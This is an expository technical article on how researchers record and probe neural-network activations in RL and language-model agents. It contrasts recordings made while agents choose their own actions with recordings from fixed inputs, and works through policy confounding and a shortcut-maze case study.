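# Recording Neural-Network Activations in Agents: Own-Policy Trajectories versus Fixed Inputs

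## What is recorded, and who chooses the inputs

An agent is a system that acts repeatedly on an environment and receives new information after each action. The environment may be a simulated maze, a video game, or a computer on which a language model runs commands. In most current agents, a neural network picks the actions. To find out what the network has learned, researchers often save the numbers its units compute while the agent runs and test whether they carry information about, say, the agent's position or the route it is about to take. The researchers can let the agent act for itself, so that its own behaviour determines what it observes, or they can feed it a sequence of inputs fixed in advance. The two choices can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

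### The loop, and what there is to record

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard picture of an agent. The agent's policy turns its internal state into an action, the environment returns a new observation, and an update function combines the old state, the action and the observation into the next state. This loop repeats until the episode ends. The policy is a rule, set by the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), that assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent has observed so far. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations and actions from one episode.

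For example, in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house without a camera or touch sensor. At each step, the agent receives the coordinates of the goal and its own position and heading relative to where it started. It then picks one of four actions: move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left, turn ten degrees right, or stop. The trained agents reached the goal in about 95% of episodes, mostly by following walls.

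Activations are the numbers that the network's units output at each step. The network uses some of them once and discards them. It carries others over to the next step as memory, called its recurrent state. An agent needs memory whenever it cannot determine its location from a single observation. In Murphy's maze example, a view of a door may fit many places in the building. Without memory, the blind agent's success rate drops to nearly zero.

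To find out what the agent's recurrent state contained, Wijmans and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a variable from activations, to tell whether the last action had ended in a collision. The agent has no collision sensor, yet the probe was right 98% of the time on new data, against 50% for guessing. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the recurrent state were enough to reach 96%.

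Probe accuracy is a representation score, meaning a number computed from activations that is meant to measure how strongly something is encoded. Other scores need no trained probe. To measure how consistently a unit responds to location, Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, averaged its activity around each point of a maze, arranged the averages in a 30-by-30 map, and computed how much the values varied within small windows of that map. The less they varied, the more strongly the unit counted as encoding place. Formally, a layer represents a feature if some mapping takes the layer's activations to that feature, but Liu and Borisyuk consider it impractical to find such a mapping, so they used this score instead. They calculated their scores at 36 checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different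 points in training. Comparing checkpoints lets a researcher follow a score as the agent learns.

Both scores summarise what happened to the agent during the recording. The map's values come from the places the agent visited, and the collision probe learns from the agent's collisions.

### Weights and inputs settle the activations

Write xₜ for everything that reaches the network at step t, hₜ for its recurrent state after that step, and θ for its weights. Then

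hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ; θ)

The blind agent's network has this form, and so does Murphy's update function if xₜ includes the previous action. Applying the function again and again from a starting state h₀ gives

hₜ = F(h₀, x₁, x₂, …, xₜ; θ)

and the activations in the other layers follow in the same way. Nothing else goes in. If the network uses no random numbers internally, and its weights stay frozen during the recording, then its activations are a function of the weights, the starting state and the history of inputs. F has no slot for who picked the actions.

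In on-policy recording, researchers record activations while the network chooses its own actions, or while it processes a transcript it produced itself. In prescribed recording, they feed the network a fixed sequence of inputs or actions that it did not choose. For one network and one starting state, the activations from the two methods can differ only if the inputs differ. This holds even if the policy draws its actions at random or the environment is unpredictable, because that randomness occurs outside F and affects the activations only through the next input.

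An action can reach the activations by two routes. The blind agent's network does not receive its own last action at all; it receives only the position and heading that resulted. Other networks take the action as an extra input. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of doing this, the plainest of which adds one term to the update:

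hₜ = σ(Wˣxₜ + Wᵃaₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the current observation together with the previous recurrent state, aₜ₋₁ encodes the previous action, the W's are weight matrices, b is a constant vector and σ is a nonlinear function. In a network like this, an action the researcher forces on the agent directly affects the next recurrent state, whatever it does to the environment. A researcher who replays a trajectory therefore has to supply the actions the agent took, which may not be the ones its policy favoured.

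It also follows that replaying a run's starting state and every input through the same checkpoint produces the same activations, even though the network no longer controls anything. Small numerical differences can remain. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) documents how the type and number of processors can alter a language model's results. But a replay that starts in the middle of an episode with an empty memory does not reproduce the original run, even if every later input matches. Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt their agent's memory at every step from only its last k observations, beginning each time from zeros. The weights and recent inputs were the same, but the agent navigated worse, and its performance improved with larger k until k reached about a thousand steps.

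The same rule applies to language models, although they work differently inside. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It has no recurrent state of the kind described above. Instead, it usually uses causal attention, in which each position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, the hidden state at position t therefore depends only on tokens 1 to t, and one pass through the network yields the states for the whole text. The model computes the same activations for a token whether it sampled that token or a researcher pasted it in, provided that everything before the token is identical, including the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat-trained models react differently to text they wrote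 themselves, but that reaction must also come from the tokens, since the model receives no other input.

Conversely, different inputs almost always produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard models of this type two different prompts lead to different states at the last token, with probability one over the random initial weights. They then ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that shared a state. The theorem does not establish whether the difference is big enough to change any particular score.

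A network's activations sometimes differ greatly between running on its own outputs and running on fixed inputs. In training, a recurrent network that generates sequences usually receives the true previous element at each step, a practice known as teacher forcing, but in use it receives its own previous output. Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, plotted the hidden states of a speech-generating network under both conditions, with the same weights. By step 500, the two sets of states occupied visibly separate regions of the plot, a two-dimensional t-SNE projection. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the plot is better evidence that the states had separated than of how far apart they were.

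Everything now turns on where the inputs come from. In the simplest setting the agent observes the full state s of the environment, and Murphy writes the probability of a trajectory τ as a product over time steps. Leaving rewards aside, it is

p(τ) = p(s₀) ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The factors marked p belong to the environment. The factor π is the policy, which the weights determine, and it appears at every step. In on-policy recording, the weights therefore both help select the inputs and turn them into activations. In prescribed recording, the weights of the network under study only turn the inputs into activations.

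### From free action to hand-built inputs

In practice, several arrangements lie between an agent acting freely and an experimenter fixing every input. Some need a donor, meaning the agent, person or script whose behaviour supplies a prescribed sequence.

| Regime | Who chose the actions | What the researcher holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Free action | The network under study | The environment and its rules |
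| Free action from fixed starting states | The network under study | The environment and the starting conditions |
| Replay of the agent's own record | The network under study, in an earlier run | The starting state and every input of that run |
| Action replay | A donor | The actions; the observations too, if the environment is deterministic and the start is the same |
| Observation replay | A donor, when the observations were first collected | The observations |
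| Hand-built inputs | The researcher, if the sequence contains actions at all | Every input |

Fixed starting states remove one source of noise when agents act freely. Liu and Borisyuk drew 50 random starting positions and headings once and reused them at every checkpoint, so that no checkpoint could score better through a lucky draw. Two checkpoints can still act differently from the first action onward, and what each observes after that depends on its own policy.

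Replaying an agent's own trajectory is mostly a convenience. It lets researchers collect activations from a layer they did not save the first time and check their replay code, since the old and new activations should match. The recording still counts as on-policy because the trajectory is replayed through the network that generated it. Replaying it through a later checkpoint gives a prescribed recording, with the earlier checkpoint as the donor.

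Action replay forces an agent to take a donor's actions while the environment generates the observations. Liu and Borisyuk call this "prescribed trajectories". They copied the action history of one agent, which took a shortcut through the maze about 60% of the time, and recorded all their other agents taking those same actions. Their maze is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start produce the same observations. With noisy sensors or other players in the environment, the same actions would produce different observations, and replay would no longer hold the agent's inputs constant. The donor can also be a simple rule instead of a trained network. In one experiment by Schlegel and colleagues, a rule that chose clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability moved the agent around a ring of ten positions, while the network only made predictions.

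In observation replay, the network receives stored observations instead of live ones from the environment. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes a version in which trained maze agents received fixed observation sequences repeatedly until their activity settled into a stable pattern. The paper's stated reason is that ordinary trajectories include exploratory and inefficient paths, which make the agent's strategy harder to isolate. The network may still compute an action at each step of the replay, but the action does not affect the next observation.

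With hand-built inputs, the researcher composes a sequence that need not have occurred in any run. For example, G. and Lindsey asked a language model to think of a food, then placed the words "Haggis is" at the start of its answer. The same model had written those words in reply to a prompt about haggis, but it had not chosen to write them in reply to this prompt. Schlegel and colleagues argue that the data for analysing recurrent agents, which have memory, must consist of coherent trajectories that the agent could meet in its environment. A researcher who splices observations together can unknowingly create a sequence that does not meet this requirement.

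Language-model agents fit the same scheme. Their actions are the messages and commands they write, and their observations are the user's replies, the contents of files and the output of tools. G. and Lindsey point out that agent transcripts therefore interleave the model's own text with large amounts of text from other sources. A transcript still counts as the agent's own if the model wrote the agent's part of it.

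When each checkpoint chooses its own actions during recording, a representation score may rise only because the agent behaves differently and so receives different inputs. A researcher may then wrongly conclude that the network encodes something better. Feeding every checkpoint the same fixed sequence avoids this mistake, but may reveal only a weak trace, or none, of an encoding that is present when the agent acts.

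## How a change in behaviour can look like a change in representation

Suppose a researcher probes an early and a late training checkpoint of the same agent, recording each while it chooses its own actions, and the probe score is higher for the late checkpoint. The score is S(θ, D), where θ is the network's weights and D is everything the network received during the recording, including starting states. The early checkpoint has weights θ₁ and its behaviour produced inputs D₁, while the late checkpoint has weights θ₂ and its behaviour produced inputs D₂. The researcher has compared S(θ₁, D₁) with S(θ₂, D₂), so the increase could come from the weights, the inputs, or both.

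### Splitting the change

Separating a change in behaviour from a change in representation takes two more measurements: the early network run on the late agent's inputs, S(θ₁, D₂), and the late network run on the early agent's inputs, S(θ₂, D₁). Running every checkpoint on every set of trajectories is called a crossed design. The numbers below are invented.

| | Early inputs D₁ | Late inputs D₂ |
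|---|---|---|
| Early weights θ₁ | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Late weights θ₂ | 0.30 | 0.60 |

On-policy recording yields only the 0.20 and the 0.60, a rise of 0.40. With all four numbers, the researcher can get from one to the other in two steps. Changing the weights first gives

S(θ₂, D₂) − S(θ₁, D₁) = [S(θ₂, D₁) − S(θ₁, D₁)] + [S(θ₂, D₂) − S(θ₂, D₁)]

0.40 = 0.10 (weights) + 0.30 (inputs)

and changing the inputs first gives

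S(θ₂, D₂) − S(θ₁, D₁) = [S(θ₂, D₂) − S(θ₁, D₂)] + [S(θ₁, D₂) − S(θ₁, D₁)]

0.40 = 0.25 (weights) + 0.15 (inputs)

Both sums are correct, yet the new weights account for a quarter of the rise in one and more than half in the other. The 0.10 is what the new weights add if the agent goes on behaving as it did early in training. The 0.25 is what they add given how it behaves now. The gap between the two is the interaction:

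I = S(θ₂, D₂) − S(θ₂, D₁) − S(θ₁, D₂) + S(θ₁, D₁) = 0.60 − 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.15

The rise therefore consists of 0.10 from changing only the weights, 0.15 from changing only the inputs, and another 0.15 that appears only when both change. Because of this interaction, the amount attributed to each change depends on which is made first. Averaging the two orders gives 0.175 for the weights and 0.225 for the inputs. The average is convenient when a single figure is needed for each, but it splits the interaction equally, whatever caused it.

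An interaction of 0.15 could have quite different causes. The late network may have learned to encode something that only the late agent encounters, such as a doorway the early agent never found. Its score on the early inputs is then low because they contain no doorway, and the interaction reflects real learning. Alternatively, each network may process the other agent's inputs poorly. A recurrent network given an unfamiliar sequence can enter memory states that its own behaviour never produces, and a probe may fail on those states even though the network encodes the variable well in normal use. The four scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

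Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, carried out a full crossing with language-model agents, though they measured success rates instead of activations. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. One checkpoint had learned by imitating demonstrations. The other had gone through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that the agent earns more reward. One checkpoint acted first, until the task was exactly two actions from completion. Then one of the two took over from a copy of that situation and tried to finish. If the first checkpoint never got that close, the episode counted as a failure. In rooms that were new to the agents, the success rates were:

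| Acted first | Imitation checkpoint finished | Reinforcement-learning checkpoint finished |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation checkpoint | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement-learning checkpoint | 48.3% | 79.2% |

The total gain is about 73 percentage points. Swapping in the better finisher adds 6.7 points when the imitation checkpoint acts first and 30.8 points when the other checkpoint does, an interaction of about 24 points.

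Liu and Qian traced the cause here to how often each checkpoint came close to success. The reinforcement-learning checkpoint came within two actions of success in 82.5% of episodes, against 13.3% for the imitation checkpoint, so skill at finishing had far more chances to show. Unfamiliar histories do not seem to have been the cause, because the imitation checkpoint finished 58.6% of the situations that the other checkpoint had reached and only 43.8% of those it had reached itself. The second figure is based on only 16 situations.

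### How behaviour gets into the score

Behaviour affects a score most directly through the places the agent visits. An agent may wander early in training and later walk straight to its goal, visiting fewer places. In an activity map like Liu and Borisyuk's, a unit's average activity is noisier at a point the agent passed twice than at one it passed a hundred times. Poor coverage therefore makes the map rougher, and the unit seems to encode place less consistently, even if no weight has changed.

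Coverage does not always change the conclusion. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used probes to compare several methods of training a network to represent video-game screens. They made the comparison with screens from an agent acting at random and again with screens from a trained agent, and saw a similar trend both times. This suggests that the comparison between methods holds for both sets of screens, though individual scores may still have differed.

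Behaviour also matters when a score depends on sorting episodes into classes, such as those in which the agent took a shortcut and those in which it did not, because the agent's own choices determine which episodes fall into each class. The shortcut class may hold a few lucky accidents early in training and hundreds of deliberate runs from all over the maze later, so the same label covers different experiences.

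Keeping only successful episodes has a similar effect. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) plotted the activations of a network controlling a robotic gripper at several points in training, using three episodes in which the agent picked up the object. For one agent, the plotted path became less jittery between episodes 5,000 and 10,000, about when the agent began to improve. The paper's description leaves unclear whether all the checkpoints processed the same three episodes, in which case the weights must be responsible, or each checkpoint supplied its own successes, in which case the arm may simply have moved more smoothly. Another agent's activations collapsed to a single point, which behaviour is unlikely to explain because the images change whenever the arm moves.

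Liu and Qian measured the effect of such a filter. Their interaction estimate was clearly positive over all episodes, but it changed sign, with a wide margin of error, when they kept only the episodes in which the first checkpoint had come within two actions of success. When a weak agent succeeds mainly on easy tasks, the filtered data contain mainly easy tasks.

Changes in episode length can also change a probe's average accuracy, and they are easier to overlook. In Liu and Qian's experiment, the imitation checkpoint acted for 44 steps on average before it arrived or stopped, and the reinforcement-learning checkpoint for about 18. Suppose a probe decodes the starting direction correctly 90% of the time in the first ten steps and 60% of the time afterwards. Averaged over 40-step episodes, its accuracy is 67.5%. If the agent learns to finish in 20 steps, the average rises to 75%, although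 the network encodes the direction no better at any step.

Finally, two agents in the same place can look at different things. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, isolated this effect by using a network with fixed weights, so any change in its activations had to come from the inputs. Fourteen adults looked at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers dimmed the parts of each photograph that a viewer had looked at less, then passed the result through CORnet-S, an image-recognition network modelled on the primate visual system. The further apart two sessions were, the more the activations for the same photograph differed in all four of the network's modules, though the effect was small. The trend disappeared when the researchers shuffled the viewers'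 fixations between sessions.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when an animal's neural responses to a fixed stimulus change over days or weeks. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, point out that gradual changes in attention, arousal or running can contribute to the shift. But behaviour does not always explain it. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* compared neural and behavioural change at each position in a maze. The neural responses changed about equally at every position, although they should have changed most where behaviour did if behaviour were the cause.

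### The damaged cart-pole agent

A study of simulated control tasks shows how hard the two explanations are to separate afterwards. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained a network to push a cart along a rail so that a hanging pole swings up and stays upright. They then ablated groups of units by holding their activations at zero, let each damaged network run its own episode, and compared its layer activity with that of the intact network. For this comparison, they reduced each layer's activations to two dimensions with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, distorts distances.

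Even in the intact network, the activity jumped from one part of the plot to another during the episode, when the cart reached the end of the rail and turned back. Meyes and colleagues considered this reversal the likely cause. The weights stayed the same during the jump, but the network received different inputs because the cart was moving the other way.

The damaged networks are harder to interpret. One of them swung the pole up, dropped it, and left it spinning at high speed until the episode ended. Its activity traced a circle far from the intact network's path. Meyes and colleagues concluded that the damage had distorted the learned representation and that this distortion led to the failure. But a spinning pole produces a repeating cycle of angles and speeds, and the intact network might also have traced a circle if it had received those inputs. In the notation above, Meyes and colleagues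 measured S(intact, intact agent's inputs) and S(damaged, damaged agent's inputs). They did not measure S(intact, damaged agent's inputs), which would show whether the circle came from the damage to the network or from the inputs it received.

The damage itself probably caused some of the difference. In another ablation, the activity departed slightly from the normal path right at the start of the swing-up, before the two carts had much time to reach different positions.

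Meyes and colleagues also noticed that activity alternated between two separate paths while the intact agent balanced the pole, even though the pole hardly moved. Their network has no recurrent state, so with fixed weights the same input always produces the same activations. This rules out their suggestion that the same state might evoke different activations depending on when the network receives it. The two paths must reflect a difference in the inputs, and they link the paths to the cart's two directions of movement.

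### Policy confounding

In the cases so far, behaviour changed which situations the network encountered. Behaviour can also change how well one variable predicts another. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) introduced the term "policy confounding" for a correlation between variables that exists only because the agent follows a particular policy.

Their main example is a small grid world called the Frozen T-Maze. A green or purple signal indicates which of two goals at the far end is the right one. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The network receives a stack of the last ten observations, which serves as its memory.

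A trained agent immediately goes up if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then follows a separate route to each goal. After the first step, its location reveals the signal, so it can find the right goal from location alone, whereas an agent that wandered at random would need to remember the signal all the way.

Suau and colleagues define a state representation Φ as a function that keeps some of the variables in the agent's history and drops the rest. Φ is *Markov* if the variables it keeps are enough to determine the reward and predict the next represented state, for every state and action. In this maze, the smallest Markov representation keeps the initial signal and the current location. Φ is *π-Markov* if the variables it keeps are enough to do this for the states and actions that occur under a policy π. Under the optimal policy, location alone is enough from the first step onward.

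A representation is confounded by π if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of inequality holds for the probabilities of the next represented state. R^π is the reward. The left side covers only the states that the policy visits. The do-operator on the right stands for an intervention: someone sets the represented variables by hand, and every state that shares those values counts, whether or not the policy would ever reach it. Take Φ to be location alone, and put the agent at the green goal. Under the optimal policy the reward is always +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If someone places the agent there, the reward may be +1 or −1. Suau and colleagues proved that whenever a policy lets a representation manage with only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation, the policy confounds it.

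To test whether agents take this shortcut, the researchers trained some with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns only from data produced by the current policy, and others with DQN (deep Q-network), which also learns from a buffer of past experience. They then tested the agents in a version of the maze with ice in the middle that slid them from the upper route to the lower one, or the reverse. The PPO agents at first improved in both the original maze and the icy one, but their performance on the ice fell once they had settled on fixed routes. The DQN agents performed optimally in both mazes.

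DQN kept working on the ice when its buffer held the last 100,000 experiences. Its performance there declined when the buffer held only the last 10,000, because nearly all the stored data then came from similar, late policies. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also kept its performance on the ice from falling. The same change failed in Key2Door, another of the researchers' grid worlds, where the agent must fetch a key before it walks to a door.

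Poor performance on ice could have other causes, so Suau and colleagues also tested how the PPO network used the signal. They gave it the same stack of observations twice, changing only the colour of the signal, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the colour affected them at the upper right of the maze, near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it affected them only at the start of the maze.

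*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) later revised the explanation of the PPO result, using the same three grid worlds. It examined the advantage, which PPO normally learns from and which is the value of an action minus the average value of the represented state. When a representation lumps several states together, the advantage gives less weight to common combinations of state and action and more to rare ones, which counteracts the correlations that the policy creates. PPO agents that learned from advantages did well in both the training mazes and the altered ones. But most PPO implementations rescale the advantages within each batch of data, and in Key2Door this rescaling was enough to bring the failure back. Learning only from the current policy's data therefore risks this failure but does not make it inevitable. Suau draws no conclusions about larger environments.

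Evidence from other settings is less direct. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) traced which past frames influenced agents with memory and found that all of them did, including frames that contained nothing useful. The paper suggests that the agents may have overfitted to the trajectories of their current policy. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes a similar problem in language-model agents that save records of past tasks. If such an agent acts on a false correlation, its action affects the next record, which may then seem to confirm the correlation. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) found that training on extra states can improve performance in new situations but can also reduce accuracy.

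### What a probe finds in a network that has dropped the signal

Suppose a network in the T-maze has kept only its location, and a researcher trains a probe to read the initial signal from its activations h. Assume that green and purple are equally common. No probe can do better than to name the more likely colour x given the activations, so the highest possible accuracy is

E[ maxₓ P(x | h) ]

where E is the average over the recorded steps. If the agent walks its own optimal routes, location determines the signal after the first step. P(x | h) is then 1 for the correct colour, and the probe can score 100%. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent takes the upper or the lower route, whatever the signal was. Location carries no information about the signal, P(x | h) is one half for each colour, and no probe can be expected to beat 50%. A network that has kept the signal can score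 100% in both cases.

| What the network kept | Agent's own optimal routes | Routes independent of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | 100% | 50% |
| Location and signal | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the early checkpoint still holds the signal and the late one has dropped it. On-policy recording can give a score of 100% for both, so the researcher sees no change. With fixed inputs whose routes are independent of the signal, the score falls from 100% to 50%. The researcher can't assume this fall is a side effect of unnatural inputs, because the network may really have dropped the signal.

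In an earlier experiment, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, 2021) trained two agents in a similar maze, where a grass or sand tile at the start indicated which way to turn at the end. One agent had a memory layer. The other had none, so it could not carry information internally from one step to the next, yet it reached the correct end in 99.0% of episodes with grass and 97.7% with sand by walking along the wall on the correct side. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, its success rate fell to 10.7% and 0.4% respectively, while the agent with memory stayed at 99.6%.

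Déletang and colleagues did not use probes, but they found that partway through an undisturbed episode, the memoryless agent was on the side of the corridor that matched the cue about 99% of the time. A probe that detected only the agent's side would therefore predict the cue with about 99% accuracy, even though the network cannot remember it.

A probe's accuracy can also rise as a policy becomes more predictable. Suau calculated how often an agent standing next to the door in Key2Door would have the key. The answer was 83.2% for an agent that chose the best action half the time and 99.9% for one that chose it 90% of the time. A probe that always answered "has the key" at that spot would improve by almost 17 points with no change in what the network encodes. A careful researcher would notice, because always guessing the more common answer would score as well as the probe. This check doesn't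 reveal the problem in the T-maze, where both colours are equally common, so guessing scores 50% and a probe that scores 100% looks like strong evidence of memory.

After 100,000 steps in the T-maze, Suau's agents trained without the advantage largely ignored the signal beyond the start and always took the same route for each colour, while those trained with it used the signal throughout and continued to vary their routes. With on-policy recording, the agents that ignored the signal could therefore get a perfect score, and those that used it could score no higher.

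However, these T-maze tests measured the network's actions, not its hidden layers. The signal was still in the stack of observations that the network received, so some layer may have carried it even when it no longer affected the choice of action. A probe on routes independent of the signal could still find it in that layer. The full fall to 50% applies only if the layer under study has lost the signal completely.

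Fixing the inputs does not help if they contain the same correlation. If the donor always goes up on green and down on purple, location still reveals the signal in the recordings, and a location-only network again scores 100%. Even if a coin toss picks the route in 10% of the recorded episodes and the rest follow the optimal policy, a location-only network can still reach 95%.

The researcher has to train the probe, as well as test it, on routes that do not depend on the signal. A probe trained only on optimal routes can get every answer right by reading the agent's location, even if the network also holds the signal. Its accuracy may then fall to 50% on coin-toss routes, wrongly suggesting that the network has lost the signal.

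## The shortcut-maze experiment that compared both recordings

Liu and Borisyuk, whose maze agents supplied several earlier examples, recorded their networks both while the agents acted for themselves and while they took another agent's actions. The researchers wanted to know whether a network encodes the route its agent is about to take. Their measure of this encoding rose as the agents learned, but they recognised that the agents' changing behaviour might explain the rise. They posted the study as a preprint in 2024 and revised it in March 2025. rankdblp's list of Borisyuk's publications, *Alla Borisyuk*, includes no journal version.

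The design comes from an earlier study, which found that people from Padua, a city of winding streets, were generally better navigators than people from Salt Lake City, which has a street grid. To stand in for different home towns, Liu and Borisyuk trained groups of agents in mazes that differed in how often they offered a shortcut. They compared the groups with each other and compared each group across stages of training. The choice of recording affects both comparisons.

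### The maze and the agents

The maze is a 300-by-300-unit square. A long wall 50 units below the top edge forms a corridor, and the invisible goal lies in the corridor's top right corner. The agent starts somewhere below the corridor, facing a random direction. It can always enter the corridor by a longer route, but in some episodes a pink section of wall vanishes and leaves a shortcut. All the other walls are white, so opening the shortcut removes the maze's main landmark.

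Each agent trains with a fixed probability p that the shortcut is open in any given episode. Across the groups of agents, p ranges from 0.1 to 0.8.

The agent sees along 12 sight lines. Each returns the distance to a wall and two numbers for the wall's colour, which makes 36 numbers per step. The agent can turn 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) left or right, move forward 10 units, or stay still. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing otherwise. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 200 steps.

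Every layer of the network has 64 units. One layer is a gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent layer. The network then splits into a branch that outputs action probabilities and a branch that predicts future reward. Liu and Borisyuk recorded the recurrent layer because it holds the agent's memory and feeds both branches. The network's only input is the 36 numbers. Like the blind agent's network, it does not receive the agent's last action, so a forced action affects the recurrent state only through what the agent sees next.

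The agents learned with PPO, the algorithm that Suau and colleagues used in their T-maze. An untrained agent moves at random until it finds the goal, which takes some agents much longer than others. The researchers therefore counted each agent's training steps from the point when its average episode length first fell below 180 steps, and trained it for another 6 million steps. They spaced the 36 checkpoints more closely early on, when performance changes fastest. They ran each checkpoint from the 50 fixed starts twice, once with the shortcut open and once with it closed.

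All groups soon found the goal about as fast as possible when the shortcut was closed. When it was open, agents trained with p = 0.1 used it only about half the time by the end of training, while those trained with p of 0.3 or more used it nearly always.

### From activations to a separation score

Liu and Borisyuk first used UMAP to reduce the 64 activations at each time step to two dimensions, then had an algorithm sort the points into four clusters. In well-trained agents, the clusters clearly separated steps inside the corridor from steps below it. They often also separated episodes in which the agent took the shortcut from those in which it went the long way. Some of this separation appeared while the agent was still below the corridor, which could mean that the network encodes where the agent is about to go.

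To measure it, the researchers sorted the time steps by position and route. The pre-entrance set contains every step below the corridor in episodes where the agent went on to use the long-path entrance. The pre-shortcut set contains every step below the corridor in episodes where it went on to use the shortcut. The score measures how far apart these two sets lie in the full 64-dimensional space, without UMAP's distortions:

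1. Treat the 64 activations at each time step as one point. Call the pre-entrance points uᵢ and the pre-shortcut points vⱼ.
2. Pair every point in the smaller set with a different point in the larger set, choosing the pairs that make the total distance as small as possible. Ignore any points left over in the larger set.
3. Divide the total by the number of pairs, N.
4. Divide again by D, the greatest distance between any two points in the activation data.

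As a formula,

W = (1 / (N · D)) · min Σ |uᵢ − vⱼ|

where the sum runs over the pairs. W is 0 if every point in the smaller set has an identical partner, and it cannot exceed 1. Dividing by D prevents W from rising just because all the activations have grown. Liu and Borisyuk call W a normalised Wasserstein distance, after a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The standard measure uses all the points in both sets. This version leaves some out when the sets differ in size, which makes it sensitive to how often the agent takes each route.

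The researchers also defined two sets for steps inside the corridor, so they had six pairs to compare. They focused on the pre-entrance and pre-shortcut pair because its score rose most during training and correlated most strongly with shortcut use. That correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a pair chosen in advance.

### How better behaviour could raise the score

When the agents acted for themselves, W rose throughout training, and agents that used the shortcut more had higher scores. Liu and Borisyuk considered an explanation that doesn't require the encoding to improve. An agent cannot take a closed shortcut, so the pre-shortcut set never includes an episode with the pink wall. The pre-entrance set includes all the closed episodes and any open ones in which the agent went the long way. An agent that often ignores the open shortcut therefore contributes episodes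 without the pink wall to both sets. Once it always takes the open shortcut, every pre-entrance episode has the pink wall and no pre-shortcut episode does. A network that only responds to pink would then separate the two sets more clearly than before.

The counts below are calculated from the paper's 50 open and 50 closed episodes, assuming that the agent reaches the corridor every time. The paper does not report these counts itself.

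| Shortcut use when open | Pre-shortcut episodes | Pre-entrance episodes | Pre-entrance episodes with the pink wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 95 | 53% |
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 67% |
| 90% | 45 | 55 | 91% |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 100% |

The set sizes can also raise W, even if the landmark has no effect on the network. When few episodes use the shortcut, each pre-shortcut point can be paired with a close match from a much larger pre-entrance set. As the sets become equal in size, every point must be paired, some with distant points.

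In an invented example with one activation instead of 64, the pre-entrance points lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the only pre-shortcut point lies at 2. It pairs with the pre-entrance point at 2, so W is 0. The agent then takes the shortcut more often, adding three more pre-shortcut points, all at 2. The four pairs now have distances of 1, 0, 1 and 2. With D = 3, W rises to 4/(4 × 3), or 0.33, even though the network's activation before a shortcut hasn't changed.

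### Three checks

Liu and Borisyuk first examined the agents after their behaviour had settled. At about 2 million steps, agents trained with p = 0.8 already used the open shortcut about 90% of the time, and their performance levelled off, but their separation score kept rising. The researchers argue that the agents' visual inputs were stable by then, so the network's encoding must have continued to strengthen. They found this somewhat surprising and suggested examining the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights.

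But performance still changed somewhat after 2 million steps. Shortcut use rose from about 90% to nearly 100%, which would remove the last few open episodes from the pre-entrance set. Even at a constant success rate, an agent's inputs can change if its paths become straighter or more alike.

The researchers next calculated the score from open episodes alone, so the pink wall appeared in neither set. Agents that used the shortcut more often still had higher scores, so the landmark's uneven distribution cannot be the whole explanation.

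The agents still chose their own routes, however, and an agent heading for the shortcut passes through different places and faces different directions than one heading for the entrance. The sets also still depend on skill. At 90% shortcut use, only five of the 50 open episodes take the long path. At 98% only one does, and at 100% the pre-entrance set is empty and W is undefined. The few remaining long-path episodes may be unusual, perhaps because they start so close to the entrance that the long path adds little distance. If so, the positions in the two sets would be further apart in the maze, which could raise W.

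In the last check, Liu and Borisyuk used the action replay described earlier instead of letting the agents choose their routes. They used the donor that took the shortcut about 60% of the time and again left the shortcut open. Every network therefore received the same views in the same order, and the donor's choices determined which steps belonged to which set. If the donor ran the usual 50 open episodes, every checkpoint had about 30 shortcut runs and 20 long-path runs. W still rose with training. Since the inputs, positions and set sizes were constant, the change must come from the weights.

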